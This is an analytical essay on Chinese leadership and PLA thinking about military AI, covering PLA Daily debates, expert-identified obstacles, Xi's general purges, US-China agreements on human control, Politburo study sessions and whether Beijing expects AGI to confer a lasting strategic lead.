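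Keyword counts have other limits. A search for "the commander decides" picks up articles that repeat the phrase in passing and can miss an article that argues the point at length in other words. It also doesn't distinguish authors who want a commander to approve every shot from those who would accept rules written beforehand. Lim says the newspaper contains almost no support for machines replacing commanders, but he doesn't report how many articles lean that way.

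Nothing appears in *PLA Daily* without institutional authorization, so the counts show what the newspaper's controllers have repeatedly approved. Lim treats this repetition as evidence of institutional commitment and makes no claim about what individual officers believe.

Takagi, a colonel in Japan's ground forces, read far fewer articles but examined their arguments. He reviewed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023 and found that 132 of them, or 36%, discussed intelligentization or the military use of AI. The most common application was decision-making, which the cautious view reserves for people. It appeared in 40 articles, ahead of unmanned weapons (27), the cognitive domain (14) and battlefield awareness (10).

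Some of these articles describe how AI's role in command might grow in three phases. In the first, an officer planning a battle asks a language model about similar battles in history. In the second, the model writes reconnaissance plans, firing plans and finally whole operational plans from the commander's guidance. In the third, AI runs the process from planning through combat and dominates the decisions. A cautious writer could accept the first two phases, so much of the disagreement is about whether the third will come.

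Takagi concluded that PLA authors understood the dangers about as well as American authors did. They wanted to go ahead anyway because they expected AI to create new forms of war in which today's objections might no longer matter. One article compared the objections to the horse manure that covered London's streets in the early twentieth century, a problem that seemed insoluble until cars replaced the horses. The comparison assumes that AI will replace the old kind of war as completely as cars replaced carriages, which the cautious writers doubt.

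### The obstacles Chinese experts name

The most detailed doubts about military AI come from specialist journals. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, defence-industry researchers 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. Most of these experts thought the United States was ahead of China in military AI, while some American officials at the time feared that China was ahead.

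Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from the 19 months up to July 2025, drawing on 16 journals in which PLA-affiliated researchers often publish. They could read only the abstracts of some articles. Most of the research was about improving weapons and the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, but its authors also named many of the problems that Bresnick had found.

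**Poor data.** Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the PLA recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it, so other units could not use it to train their systems. Other writers found too little data on underwater conditions and complex air combat. A model trained on a narrow set of examples tends to do well on familiar cases but badly on new ones, which an enemy will try to present. *PLA Daily* writers call this the "high score, low ability" trap, and one warned that a model with skewed training data might direct fire at secondary targets. That would waste much of the system's speed.

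Researchers propose filling the gaps with simulated data or with methods that learn from small samples. Simulated data helps only to the extent that its designers correctly guessed what a war would look like.

The PLA has no data from a recent war, and some of the writers Bresnick reviewed pointed out that its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. An AI system trained on those exercises may learn how the PLA rehearses rather than how it would fight. Even wartime data would need careful labelling, because deception and confusion make it hard to know afterwards what a sensor detected. The United States could have better data from its recent wars, but it fought much weaker opponents in them, so neither country has data from the kind of war over Taiwan that both are preparing for.

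Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and the tests are expensive and sometimes dangerous. A drone needs testing on its own and again as part of a swarm, where it may behave differently. Several experts also thought the PLA lacked common standards for such tests. Officers who don't trust a system will use up the time it saved by checking its answers, while officers who trust it too readily will act on its mistakes.

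An enemy could deceive the PLA's systems with false signals, maps and videos. Two authors in the RAND sample expected AI to "change the nature of the fog of war" instead of lifting it. The more an army relies on software to interpret the battlefield, the more an enemy gains by fooling it, so deception could turn an AI advantage into a disadvantage. Software can also mislead its users without enemy deception. *PLA Daily* authors worry about "information cocoons", in which a system keeps showing commanders the patterns it already recognizes and they stop looking for others.

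Takagi found warnings that operators could lose control of unmanned weapons, which might act against their intentions or kill civilians indiscriminately. The writers Bresnick studied added that an enemy could hack a system and take it over, and that nobody could fully explain why a neural network had made a given choice, which makes its failures hard to predict. A commander who took these risks seriously would keep such weapons away from friendly troops and crowded waters, or would require approval before each strike. Both precautions give up some of the speed and mass that make autonomous weapons attractive.

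Fast AI systems may push both sides towards striking first, and a clash may escalate before political leaders understand what has happened. This risk would make an AI advantage less useful even if every system worked as designed. China might win the first exchange against American forces and face a nuclear crisis as a result, so a prudent leader might refuse to use the advantage in full.

Takagi and Bresnick both found plenty of discussion of escalation, while Wang and colleagues found little and suggested it might be a blind spot. The difference may come largely from how the three studies chose their material. Bresnick searched for articles that combined AI or machine learning with terms such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which partly selected for an interest in escalation. The RAND sample included many technical journals, such as *Tactical Missile Technology*,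 whose authors have little reason to discuss how wars start. Wang and colleagues also allow that the PLA may discuss escalation in classified journals or leave it to civilian experts.

When PLA authors discuss the danger openly, they may present it as an American one. Shi Haiming and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology warned that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for military intervention abroad, and gave "an individual hegemonic country" as their example.

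Some obstacles on the list may not be admissions of weakness. Criticizing the PLA openly can damage a Chinese expert's career, so Bresnick also counted recommendations as evidence of problems. But an engineer who recommends more research on underwater sensors may be describing a serious gap or asking for a grant, and may well be doing both. Most of the articles Bresnick reviewed also predate ChatGPT, so their assessments of what AI can do are out of date, although better models alone do not supply combat data or prevent deception.

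Bresnick found that these authors still favoured developing AI despite the risks, because they thought it offered the PLA its best chance of beating a stronger opponent.

### Did Xi purge his generals because he trusts machines more?

On 24 January 2026, China's defence ministry announced that Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department, were under investigation. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Their removal left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who had never commanded troops in the field, on the CMC. Liu's post, which oversees operational planning, fell vacant for the first time since the Cultural Revolution. In August, Lim cited an estimate that the PLA had permanent appointees in barely a fifth of its key leadership posts.

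*PLA Daily* has argued for years that experienced commanders are irreplaceable, yet Xi has removed most of those at the top while the PLA invests in software for military decisions. Lim thinks the purge and the investment both come from distrust of the officer corps, and that Xi may be betting on AI to make up for the people he has removed. He builds on a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article in which Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul used procurement records to suggest that China's leaders might want AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

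The idea has some support elsewhere. The PLA itself says, in its list of "five incapables", that some of its officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that PLA leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to get around disloyal officers if corruption at the top persists. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* describes an "AI commander" that researchers gave supreme command in computer war games because too few human commanders were available. This is weaker support, since it was a laboratory simulation and the researchers were responding to a shortage of players rather than distrust of generals.

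The timing only loosely fits Lim's argument. Xi called for faster intelligentization in 2017, and in 2022 he appointed the commission members he later removed. Distrust of those men can't have started the AI programme, though it may have made the programme more attractive. Xi had also purged senior generals before 2017, so a broader distrust of officers could predate both his call and the 2022 appointments.

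Lim's own evidence raises another difficulty. He argues that if AI is replacing weakened commanders, the leadership is imposing this on the PLA against the position in its newspaper, *PLA Daily*. But the newspaper belongs to the CMC, which Xi chairs. If he wanted officers to accept machines in place of commanders, he could have the newspaper prepare them for it, yet it kept printing the opposite view. Xi may agree with this cautious view, or he may find it useful for reassuring officers, whatever he plans.

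A leader who wanted machines because he doubted his officers' loyalty would need to trust the machines, or at least the people who build and run them. Wang and colleagues looked for PLA work on "politically reliable" AI and found no articles specifically about it. They suggest that the PLA may assume its systems are reliable. Even so, the absence of such articles is surprising if replacing disloyal officers was an important motive for adopting AI.

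The purges have several explanations that do not involve AI. Lim himself suggests that Xi may be leaving posts empty because he accepts weaker readiness in exchange for political reliability, or because he now exercises authority through his personal staff and so regards the commission as increasingly ceremonial. Some analysts think Zhang and Liu clashed with Xi over how quickly the PLA could modernize. Rob Pierce argues that China's political system constantly produces new reasons to purge. Joel Wuthnow thinks the disruption is temporary and that better-qualified commanders will arrive in the late 2020s. Competition with the United States can also explain China's investment in military AI, even without the purges.

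The public record therefore can't rule out that the two policies have separate causes. Lim's account would be more convincing if the PLA gave software some of the vacant posts' authority, or if Xi left those posts empty while command systems spread. The leadership's promotion of Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo in October suggests that Xi values political control, but it fits either explanation. If Lim is right about the motive, Xi's interest in AI would mainly show how little he trusts his officers. He could want a substitute for bad generals without believing that AI decides wars.

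### Frightened officers and bad data

Lim argues more convincingly about how the purges affect military data than about Xi's motive. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness. If an AI system that advises commanders relies on those reports, its output will repeat the exaggeration and make it look precise. AI would then work worst where the leadership most needed it, because the fear that made officers unreliable would also have corrupted the data.

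The leadership knows about the false reporting. Lim notes that new CMC disciplinary rules in late 2025 cautioned units against faking their readiness for war or inventing training results. The term for data fabrication appeared in *PLA Daily* six times in all of 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. The newspaper's coverage of AI training data quality also grew, from nine articles in 2018 to 77 in 2025. But when Lim searched for articles connecting the two subjects, he found none that discussed military units under pressure corrupting the data for AI.

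PLA authors may have missed the connection, or they may know that they can't publish it because it would mean blaming Xi's campaign. Lim accepts that public sources don't show which is true. Either way, PLA authors can't debate the problem in the newspaper where the PLA discusses most other weaknesses in military AI.

False reports would harm a planning tool that relies on readiness reports, supply records and personnel files, but they mostly wouldn't affect a system that identifies ships from radar or satellite images. Sensors might help Xi catch false reports if software compared a unit's claims about its vehicles with data from the vehicles. A distrustful leader would then have a reason to want AI besides replacing commanders.

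### What China has promised other governments

In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes this as the first such agreement between the two countries, after months of reported Chinese reluctance to hold any nuclear arms talks. The agreement did not cover conventional weapons, to which most of the PLA's writing on autonomy applies. Before Xi met Donald Trump in May 2026, Chinese analysts told the South China Morning Post that the two sides might move on to more detailed talks about the agreement.

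The American account of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 goes much further. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had just returned from the trip. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that uses "SI" ("super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). He also said SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

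Requiring a person in every military decision might rule out an air-defence battery that fires on its own, while banning the launch of major operations without human approval would not. Bessent did not say which of these two commitments Xi had accepted.

The Chinese account is shorter. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout does not mention military decisions. It says that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for relations, but attributes the sentence on AI only to Xi. The presidents of China, Russia and the United States also issued a joint statement that day, promising a dialogue on nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S.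 to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) mentions no commitment on AI in its account of the statement.

Xi may have agreed to more in private than Xinhua reported, since readouts leave out most of a conversation. But a recent discrepancy gives reason for caution about American accounts of what he has accepted. In September, when Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, the White House said they had also agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xinhua's English readout in November still said "artificial intelligence".

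Even Bessent's broader version might not require the PLA to change much. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. If "involved" can mean that an officer wrote the rules in advance, PLA theorists who want weapons to choose their own targets could accept the agreement too.

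## AI as a foundation of national power: what Xi and the Politburo say

Most of Xi's public remarks on AI concern the economy. He has called the technology strategic since 2018 and has told officials to spread it through factories, laboratories and hospitals, but he has said very little about its role in war. The readouts of three Politburo study sessions, in October 2018, April 2025 and July 2026, are the best record of how his wording has changed.

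### October 2018: the lead goose

Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured to the Politburo on 31 October 2018. He sat on a committee that the government formed that year to help carry out its 2017 AI plan. According to ChinaTalk, he is better known as the director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which has military ties.

In the readout, translated by DigiChina, Xi said AI had a "lead goose" effect, meaning that he expected progress in AI to pull other industries forward. He asked officials to use AI to raise "the productivity of all factors", or how much the country produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The uses he listed included medicine, transport, sport, housing and domestic service. He also wanted Chinese scientists to do original research in the "no man's land" beyond existing knowledge, and China to control the core technologies itself.

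The readout has no passage on the armed forces. National security comes up once, in a sentence about preventing AI's risks, and the closest Xi came to discussing the use of force was a line about applying AI in public security, which mostly means policing. But the session was about what civilian officials should do, and Xi had called on the PLA to speed up intelligentization only a year earlier, so the omission doesn't show that he had lost interest in military AI.

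Xi went beyond the economy at the earlier session, saying that AI was having a profound influence on "the structure of international politics and economics". This is the closest either AI session's readout comes to claiming that AI will settle the balance of power between states. In the 2025 readout, he said only that AI was changing how people produce and live. AI had advanced enormously between the two sessions, so if Xi was becoming convinced that it would settle the balance of power, he had every reason to repeat or strengthen his earlier statement. He may have done so at the session and the readout left it out.

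### April 2025: applications and self-reliance

Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University who works on computer vision and robotics, gave the lecture on 25 April 2025. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released impressive models a few months earlier. ChinaTalk thinks this prompted the session, because planning that began in January would have finished around April. The session came nearly two and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, about the same interval as between AlphaGo's victory at Go and the 2018 session. If the leaders had thought a lead of a few months could become permanent, they would probably have wanted a briefing sooner, although they may have had one in private.

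In CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, Xi's main message was that China should be self-reliant in AI and "strongly oriented toward applications". He had made similar points in 2018, but Xinhua now put them in the headline. He told officials to face China's "disparities" with other countries and to concentrate on high-end chips and foundational software, the basic programs on which other software runs. US export restrictions had made both more urgent. He then listed policies that could help, including tax, government procurement, intellectual property and AI education at every stage of schooling.

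Xi also listed China's advantages: plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many places to use AI and a huge market. All four help a country apply AI more than invent it. He named weaknesses in basic theory, chips and software, which matter most for building the most advanced systems. China therefore had a practical reason to emphasize applications, whatever Xi believed about where the technology was heading.

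Xi did not mention war, the PLA or the United States. He said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of danger and respond to emergencies. In 2018 he gave risk a few lines at the end of a passage on public services.

### Supremacy or adoption?

Specialists disagreed about what the 2025 readout showed. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, the researcher Kristy Loke argued that China believes it can win its competition with the United States by adopting AI widely, without racing to AGI. Loke noted that after ChatGPT appeared, the government worked on market reform and wider access to computing power and data rather than concentrating key resources in a few chosen AGI companies.

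Paul Triolo of the Asia Society saw much more alarm among China's leaders. He thought they probably regarded falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and increasingly sensed that the United States was racing to AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it. He saw Xi's call to master chips and software as a direct response.

The readout supports Loke better than Triolo on what Xi asked officials to do. Triolo relies on the circumstances of the session, especially American policy, and the readout describes no threat to China's existence. But Loke also claims more than the readout supports, since Xi did not say what winning would mean or whom China had to beat. A leader could order factories to adopt AI because he believes adoption decides the contest, or because he has too few advanced chips to compete in any other way.

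Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the message had changed since 2018. Xi did not mention generative AI, language models, agents or AGI, and Zheng was an older kind of machine-learning researcher who did not specialise in the areas that had recently drawn excitement. Official summaries are often vague about technology, but the 2018 readout named deep learning, the leading technique of its day, so vagueness is a less convincing explanation for the absence of language models from the 2025 text.

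Others in the forum paid more attention to the warning about risk. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a consultancy that works on AI safety in China, pointed out that Xi had not named any particular risk and might have meant runaway systems, online rumours, job losses or all three. Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, thought outsiders gave too much weight to China's motives, because governments everywhere were investing in AI in response to the same economic and political pressures.

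### July 2026: one sentence for the PLA

The session of 30 July 2026 was about modernizing the armed forces, and the lecturer, Sun Zheng, came from the CMC's strategic planning office. According to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), Xi called for "enhancing military application of unmanned intelligent technologies" and for further work on the PLA's network information system, to "gradually establish an intelligent military system".

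This is the only sentence in the readout about AI. The unmanned technologies it mentions are mainly drones and other uncrewed vehicles, and the software that runs them. The network information system belongs to the older programme of informatization, so Xi was asking the PLA to finish connecting its forces while it added AI. The word "gradually" does not suggest that he thought a rival was about to gain an unbeatable lead. He didn't say what an intelligent military system would do in a war or whether it would decide the outcome.

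Xi wanted "decisive progress" in modernizing national defence, of which AI is one part. He also said that all modernization should be judged by combat capability, and asked for realistic trials and training. These demands fit the complaints in *PLA Daily* about units that receive intelligent equipment and carry on as before.

Xinhua's Chinese readout is longer than the English one and orders Xi's remarks differently. In the Chinese version, Xi offers some praise for the PLA's progress, then discusses political loyalty, the Party's absolute leadership of the army, and corruption before he turns to technology. The English version puts the intelligent military system before loyalty. The Chinese order is the better guide to his priorities, since he had by then removed most of his senior commanders. There is also precedent for taking the political passages seriously, as ChinaTalk notes that a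 July 2023 study session on military governance came shortly before a wave of purges in which nine generals lost their positions that December.

Foreign coverage could give a different impression. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026), an Indian newspaper report, put AI in its headline and said that unmanned technologies "broadly mean AI tools", though many military drones have a remote pilot and very little AI.

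| | October 2018 | April 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI | AI | Modernizing the armed forces |
| Lecturer | Gao Wen, professor | Zheng Nanning, professor | Sun Zheng, CMC planning office |
| Purpose of AI | Productivity, new industries, public services | Industrial applications, faster research | Combat capability |
| Main weakness Xi named | Core technologies | Chips, software, basic theory | Political loyalty, corruption |
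| On military AI | Nothing | Nothing | One sentence |

### The general-purpose-technology reading

Many analysts conclude from this record that China's leaders value AI much as earlier governments valued electricity. Xi made the comparison himself in his keynote speech to the World AI Conference (2026), where he placed AI after the steam engine, electricity and the internet, inventions that had each produced "a giant leap in economic and social development".

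On this view, AI adds to national power slowly and indirectly. Firms have to adopt it and then reorganize their work around it. Workers then produce more, which gives the state more tax revenue and better industries. The state can use these to pay for or build almost anything, including weapons. Each step takes years, and a country can fail at any of them.

AI Plus, the national programme that the State Council (China's cabinet) set out in August 2025, follows this logic closely. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) lists its six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance, and international cooperation. They cover laboratory research, farming, smart cars, medical diagnosis, elder care, policing and disaster response. Defence is not one of the six. In its *Blue Book on AI Safety Governance* (2026), the China Academy of Information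 and Communications Technology, a state-backed research institute, describes the intended effect as a flywheel in which new technology creates applications, which then lead to more new technology.

In January 2026, an official from the body that supervises China's state-owned companies said they had created more than a thousand uses for AI, according to Quanzhou Evening News' *Central Firms' "AI+" Campaign Makes Positive Progress* (2026). The two national grid companies used it to dispatch power and predict faults, and state carmakers were trying out intelligent robots in their factories. Many of the thousand uses may save hardly any labour, and the official gave no figure for productivity.

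The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, has more authority than any of these sources. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. Word counts can mislead, but the plan's structure also supports the conclusion that AI has become more important. The plan includes a separate action plan for AI Plus, and Triolo describes AI as the "organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation, no longer one priority among many.

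The plan calls for "decisive" breakthroughs in "key core technologies", which include chips and basic software. It does not use the word to describe what AI will do to China's rivals. Its only mention of AGI is a modest line about exploring ways towards it.

Contributors to the forum also identified problems that could stop AI from spreading the way China's leaders hope. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, cited an estimate that China uses about 28% of its potential for cloud computing services, compared with roughly 60% in the United States.

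The figure is a "cloud utilization rate" from a state-backed institute, and Schaefer traces the gap to state firms and agencies that kept running their own small data centres. Ben Murphy of CSET pointed to another old problem. Chinese universities and state institutes make many of the country's discoveries but have weak links to the companies that could sell them. If AI's value depends on adoption, these ordinary failings could hurt China more than being a few months late in building the best model.

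Some Chinese experts also describe the competition this way. According to Ma Jun's *Generative AI Is Accelerating* (2026), Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, called it a marathon with a blurred finish line. He said the winner would be whoever spread AI most efficiently, and that a breakthrough in one country would not decide the outcome. Wu, who was speaking at a cybersecurity conference, also argued that people won't use AI widely until they trust it to be safe, which would make his own field of cybersecurity essential to winning.

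### Matt Sheehan's version

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says AI is now "far and away the technology" China's leaders "care the most about" (Thompson 2026, *How China Thinks About AI*, a collection of interviews). He thinks Xi expects it to help a huge number of industries.

According to Sheehan, Chinese leaders interpret AI news differently from people in Washington. Americans who work on AI have long expected AGI, so they treat each safety incident or solved mathematics problem as a clue to how close it is. Chinese leaders don't start with that expectation. When a model proves a famous theorem, a Chinese official may ask which laboratories could use the model rather than whether superintelligence is coming, as an American official may.

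In the heading that introduces Sheehan's remarks, Thompson calls AI one of China's many technology bets, alongside cars and energy, but Sheehan's own words are stronger. A leader can rank AI above every other technology without expecting it to lead to AGI. That view fits both the plan's 52 mentions of AI and the single modest line on AGI.

Chorzempa thinks Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most outsiders believe, and notes in the same interviews that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name it as their goal. This is compatible with Sheehan's view, which was about the political leadership. But the leaders could hear a different view from companies they increasingly depend on, and could change their own.

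Thompson quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that China's strength in manufacturing and shortage of chips shape how it sees AI's future, while the United States, which has plenty of chips, sees a different one. If so, China's emphasis on applications partly reflects its resources, and could weaken if chips became plentiful.

### Economic and military strength as one project

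Party texts link economic growth and military power more closely than the general-purpose reading can suggest. In July 2026, Xi called military modernization a natural part of "Chinese modernization", the Party's name for its programme of national development. In the Chinese readout, he also said the armed forces could modernize only by strengthening an "integrated national strategic system", arrangements for civilian and military bodies to plan and build together. He told ministries and local governments to give the armed forces strong support. Xinhua's English report omits this passage.

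AI suits this arrangement because much of it has both civilian and military uses. The same chips can train a model for a hospital or a missile unit. Computer vision, Zheng's field, helps robots find parts on an assembly line and police find faces in a crowd, and it could help a drone find a tank. An engineer trained at a car company can later work for a weapons maker. So although the leaders said nothing about war in 2018 and 2025, they could still expect the PLA to benefit from what they ordered.

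The five-year plan's language gives this reading some support. Chorzempa points to its instructions to officials to "storm heavily fortified positions" and win the "strategic initiative" in fierce international competition. But the Party has used military language for economic campaigns since Mao's time. Chorzempa also finds the plan similar to its American counterpart, which aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

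Almost any industrial policy would fit the counter-reading, since a richer country can afford a stronger army. Leaders who wanted AI mainly for weapons would have little reason to make consumption and public welfare two of AI Plus's six areas, or to include elder care and smart homes. But Xi keeps returning to chips and foundational software, which the PLA needs as much as any company does.

The leaders probably want both economic and military strength and see the economy as the source of military strength. This view implies the long-run claim about AI, but it doesn't require them to accept the battle claim or the idea of an irreversible lead.

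### Xi at the World AI Conference

Xi gave his fullest public speech on AI at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, thirteen days before the military session. Sylvia Ma (2026) reports in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era* that he had not attended the conference in person before, though it began in 2018. Donald Trump had just used a televised address to accuse China of a vast theft of American election data.

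Xi asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and said countries must ensure that AI is "always under human control". He added that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He objected to governments that stretch the idea of national security to cover AI and put their own security above other people's. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places and promised to help 30 of them use a Chinese AI system for weather warnings.

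Xi clearly aimed the line about a solo performance at the United States, though he did not name it. The line might reflect a fear that one country could dominate the rest through AI, but any country in second place would say the same, because a rule against monopoly restrains the leading country most. Xi was speaking to foreign officials, many from countries that China hopes will use its technology, so the speech is better evidence of how he wants to present China than of what he expects AI to do.

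His remarks on control are harder to explain as diplomacy alone. In the Chinese text of the speech, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control. The word he used, *shikong*, could refer to a system that escapes its operators or to a technology that society fails to regulate. Xi did not say which he meant. He also did not mention weapons, so his call for human control left open how much autonomy a PLA drone should have.

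### Chen Yixin on political security

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, runs China's main civilian intelligence service. On 13 September 2026, he published a long essay on AI in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, the agency that regulates and censors the internet. It is one official's signed article, but part of it summarizes Xi's thinking under eight headings, and Chen would have taken care to summarize it accurately.

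In the opening, which Caixin reprinted, he calls AI the "main battlefield" of technological competition and a new arena for great-power rivalry. The summary of Xi's views comes much closer to describing AI as a general-purpose technology. In Cowhig's translation, Chen says AI creates "strong spillovers" that drive development in other fields, so the state must treat it as a strategic industry.

Chen then sets out six dangers, which the financial website JRJ printed in Chinese. They come in this order:

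| Danger | Chen's main concern |
|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, rumours and automated accounts that turn people against the Party |
| Cyberattack | Models that find and exploit software flaws at scale |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign spies with AI tools, and Chinese users who give data to foreign products |
| Technological monopoly | Countries that use their lead to restrict others |
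| Social order | Opaque algorithms, misuse of personal data, laws that lag behind |
| War | Algorithms that sense, judge and strike more precisely |

On political security, Chen writes that more than 500 million people in China use AI products. He says hostile forces can now produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, which "poses a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security", in China Daily's wording (*Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). Thousands of versions of a false story, each written to sound like an ordinary person, are much harder for censors to catch than a single one.

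Foreign commentators focused on this part. Catherine Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) observed that Chen never mentions human extinction and is most concerned about social stability. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Le Grand Continent, 2026) went further, arguing that the Party worries most about its hold on politics and that Beijing sees the AI race as inseparable from keeping control. Xi's remark in Shanghai about loss of control suggests that the leadership's worries may extend beyond those in Chen's essay.

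The passage on war received less attention, but it is the strongest statement on military AI by any senior civilian official in these sources. Chen says AI is "fundamentally" changing the form of military struggle, and that whoever can use algorithms to sense, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. He cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which he says armed forces used AI to combine intelligence, identify targets and help commanders decide. He concludes that AI is moving from a "supporting role" to a "key role".

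This comes close to claiming that AI decides battles, though Chen writes "key" rather than "decisive". He cites a real war, while many PLA theorists describe hypothetical ones, but he doesn't try to show how much AI contributed. The United States and Israel already had far better aircraft, weapons and intelligence than Iran before they added AI.

### Control at home and advantage in war

Chen put political security first and war last, and in July Xi dealt with the army's loyalty before its technology. The order of Chen's list is weak evidence that China's leaders fear losing control at home more than they hope to gain on the battlefield. His ministry's job is to protect the Party from subversion, not to fight wars, and the defence minister might have listed weapons first. Chen also invokes the Party's general security doctrine, which treats political security as the foundation of every other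 kind.

The two concerns also overlap. Chen describes the flood of rumours as "cognitive warfare", which PLA theorists would like to use on an enemy. His warning that AI threatens the Party is partly a claim about what AI can do in a conflict. A leader who believes that disinformation could bring down a government has reason both to defend against it and to use it.

The leadership has promoted AI, including to the public, rather than slowing it down, so fear of losing control is probably not its stronger motive. AI Plus aims to put the technology into nearly every part of daily life, and Chen himself tells officials to seize its opportunities as well as guard against its dangers. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, takes a similar approach. Legal scholar Zou Xuegeng (2026) explains in *Safeguarding the Healthy Development of AI with Cybersecurity Law*, an article on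 the *Qiushi* website, that the law regulates AI without treating it as a hazard to wall off. The law supports research and computing infrastructure, and raises the maximum fine for network operators whose failures do especially serious harm to 10 million yuan.

Open models are harder to control. Once a company publishes one, anyone can copy it and try to remove its restrictions, and the censors cannot recall it. Chen warns that open-source agent tools, including one nicknamed "lobster" that became popular in early 2026, can let outsiders take over a user's device or obtain private data. Xi nevertheless encouraged open source in Shanghai. He seems willing to accept some loss of control in exchange for faster adoption and more influence abroad.

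Xi has shown no such flexibility about the army. Control and military advantage usually don't conflict, since the Party can censor chatbots and buy drones at the same time, but they would if a system gave field commanders enough information and autonomy to fight well without instructions from Beijing. Xi told the Politburo in July that the gun must always obey the Party, and he has already accepted the loss of his most experienced generals. He would probably turn down a faster force if he trusted it less.

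## Whether Beijing expects human-level AI to give one country a lasting lead

Some American officials and company heads expect that the first country to build AGI or superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that nobody could reverse. The readouts of Xi's study sessions on AI contain no such claim. Analysts who think China's leaders hold this view, or are coming to hold it, rely on other documents, some of which mention AGI by name. Critics respond that the Chinese term for AGI often means something much more ordinary.

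### How a lead of months could last

The claim depends on AI doing AI research. Suppose a rival is six months behind. If the abilities of AI systems double every six months, the leader's systems are twice as good. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead makes them 64 times as good. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure ability on a single scale, but the example shows how a short delay could become a very large gap in ability.

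The rival is still only six months behind, though, and will reach the leader's present level in six months. For the lead to last, the leader has to use it before then, perhaps by disabling the rival's computers or making its nuclear weapons useless, while keeping control of its own AI system. So someone can expect AGI soon, and even expect it to improve itself, without believing it would give any country a permanent lead.

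A government that expected AGI to give one country a lasting lead might consider sabotage or war to stop a rival from reaching it first. American guesses about what Beijing believes also affect American policy. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The English translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), a *PLA Daily* article, cites this recommendation and warns that the United States risks needless escalation if it overestimates China's ambitions and could be caught by surprise if it underestimates them.

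### A term with two meanings

In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo stressed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). According to ChinaTalk, this was the first time China's top leaders had used the term. *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means "general" or "in common use", so the phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. A chatbot that translates, writes code and drafts letters is already general-purpose, compared with a program that only recognizes faces.

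Official media often explain a new phrase after the leaders have used it. A couple of months after the Politburo meeting, a *People's Daily* opinion piece referred to it and contrasted *tongyong* AI with specialized AI. According to ChinaTalk, the piece was about systems that can do many tasks, not systems smarter than people. The industry ministry then made *tongyong* AI a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described included data centres with just 1,024 AI chips. Officials who thought the Politburo had ordered a race to human-level AI would probably have asked for more chips.

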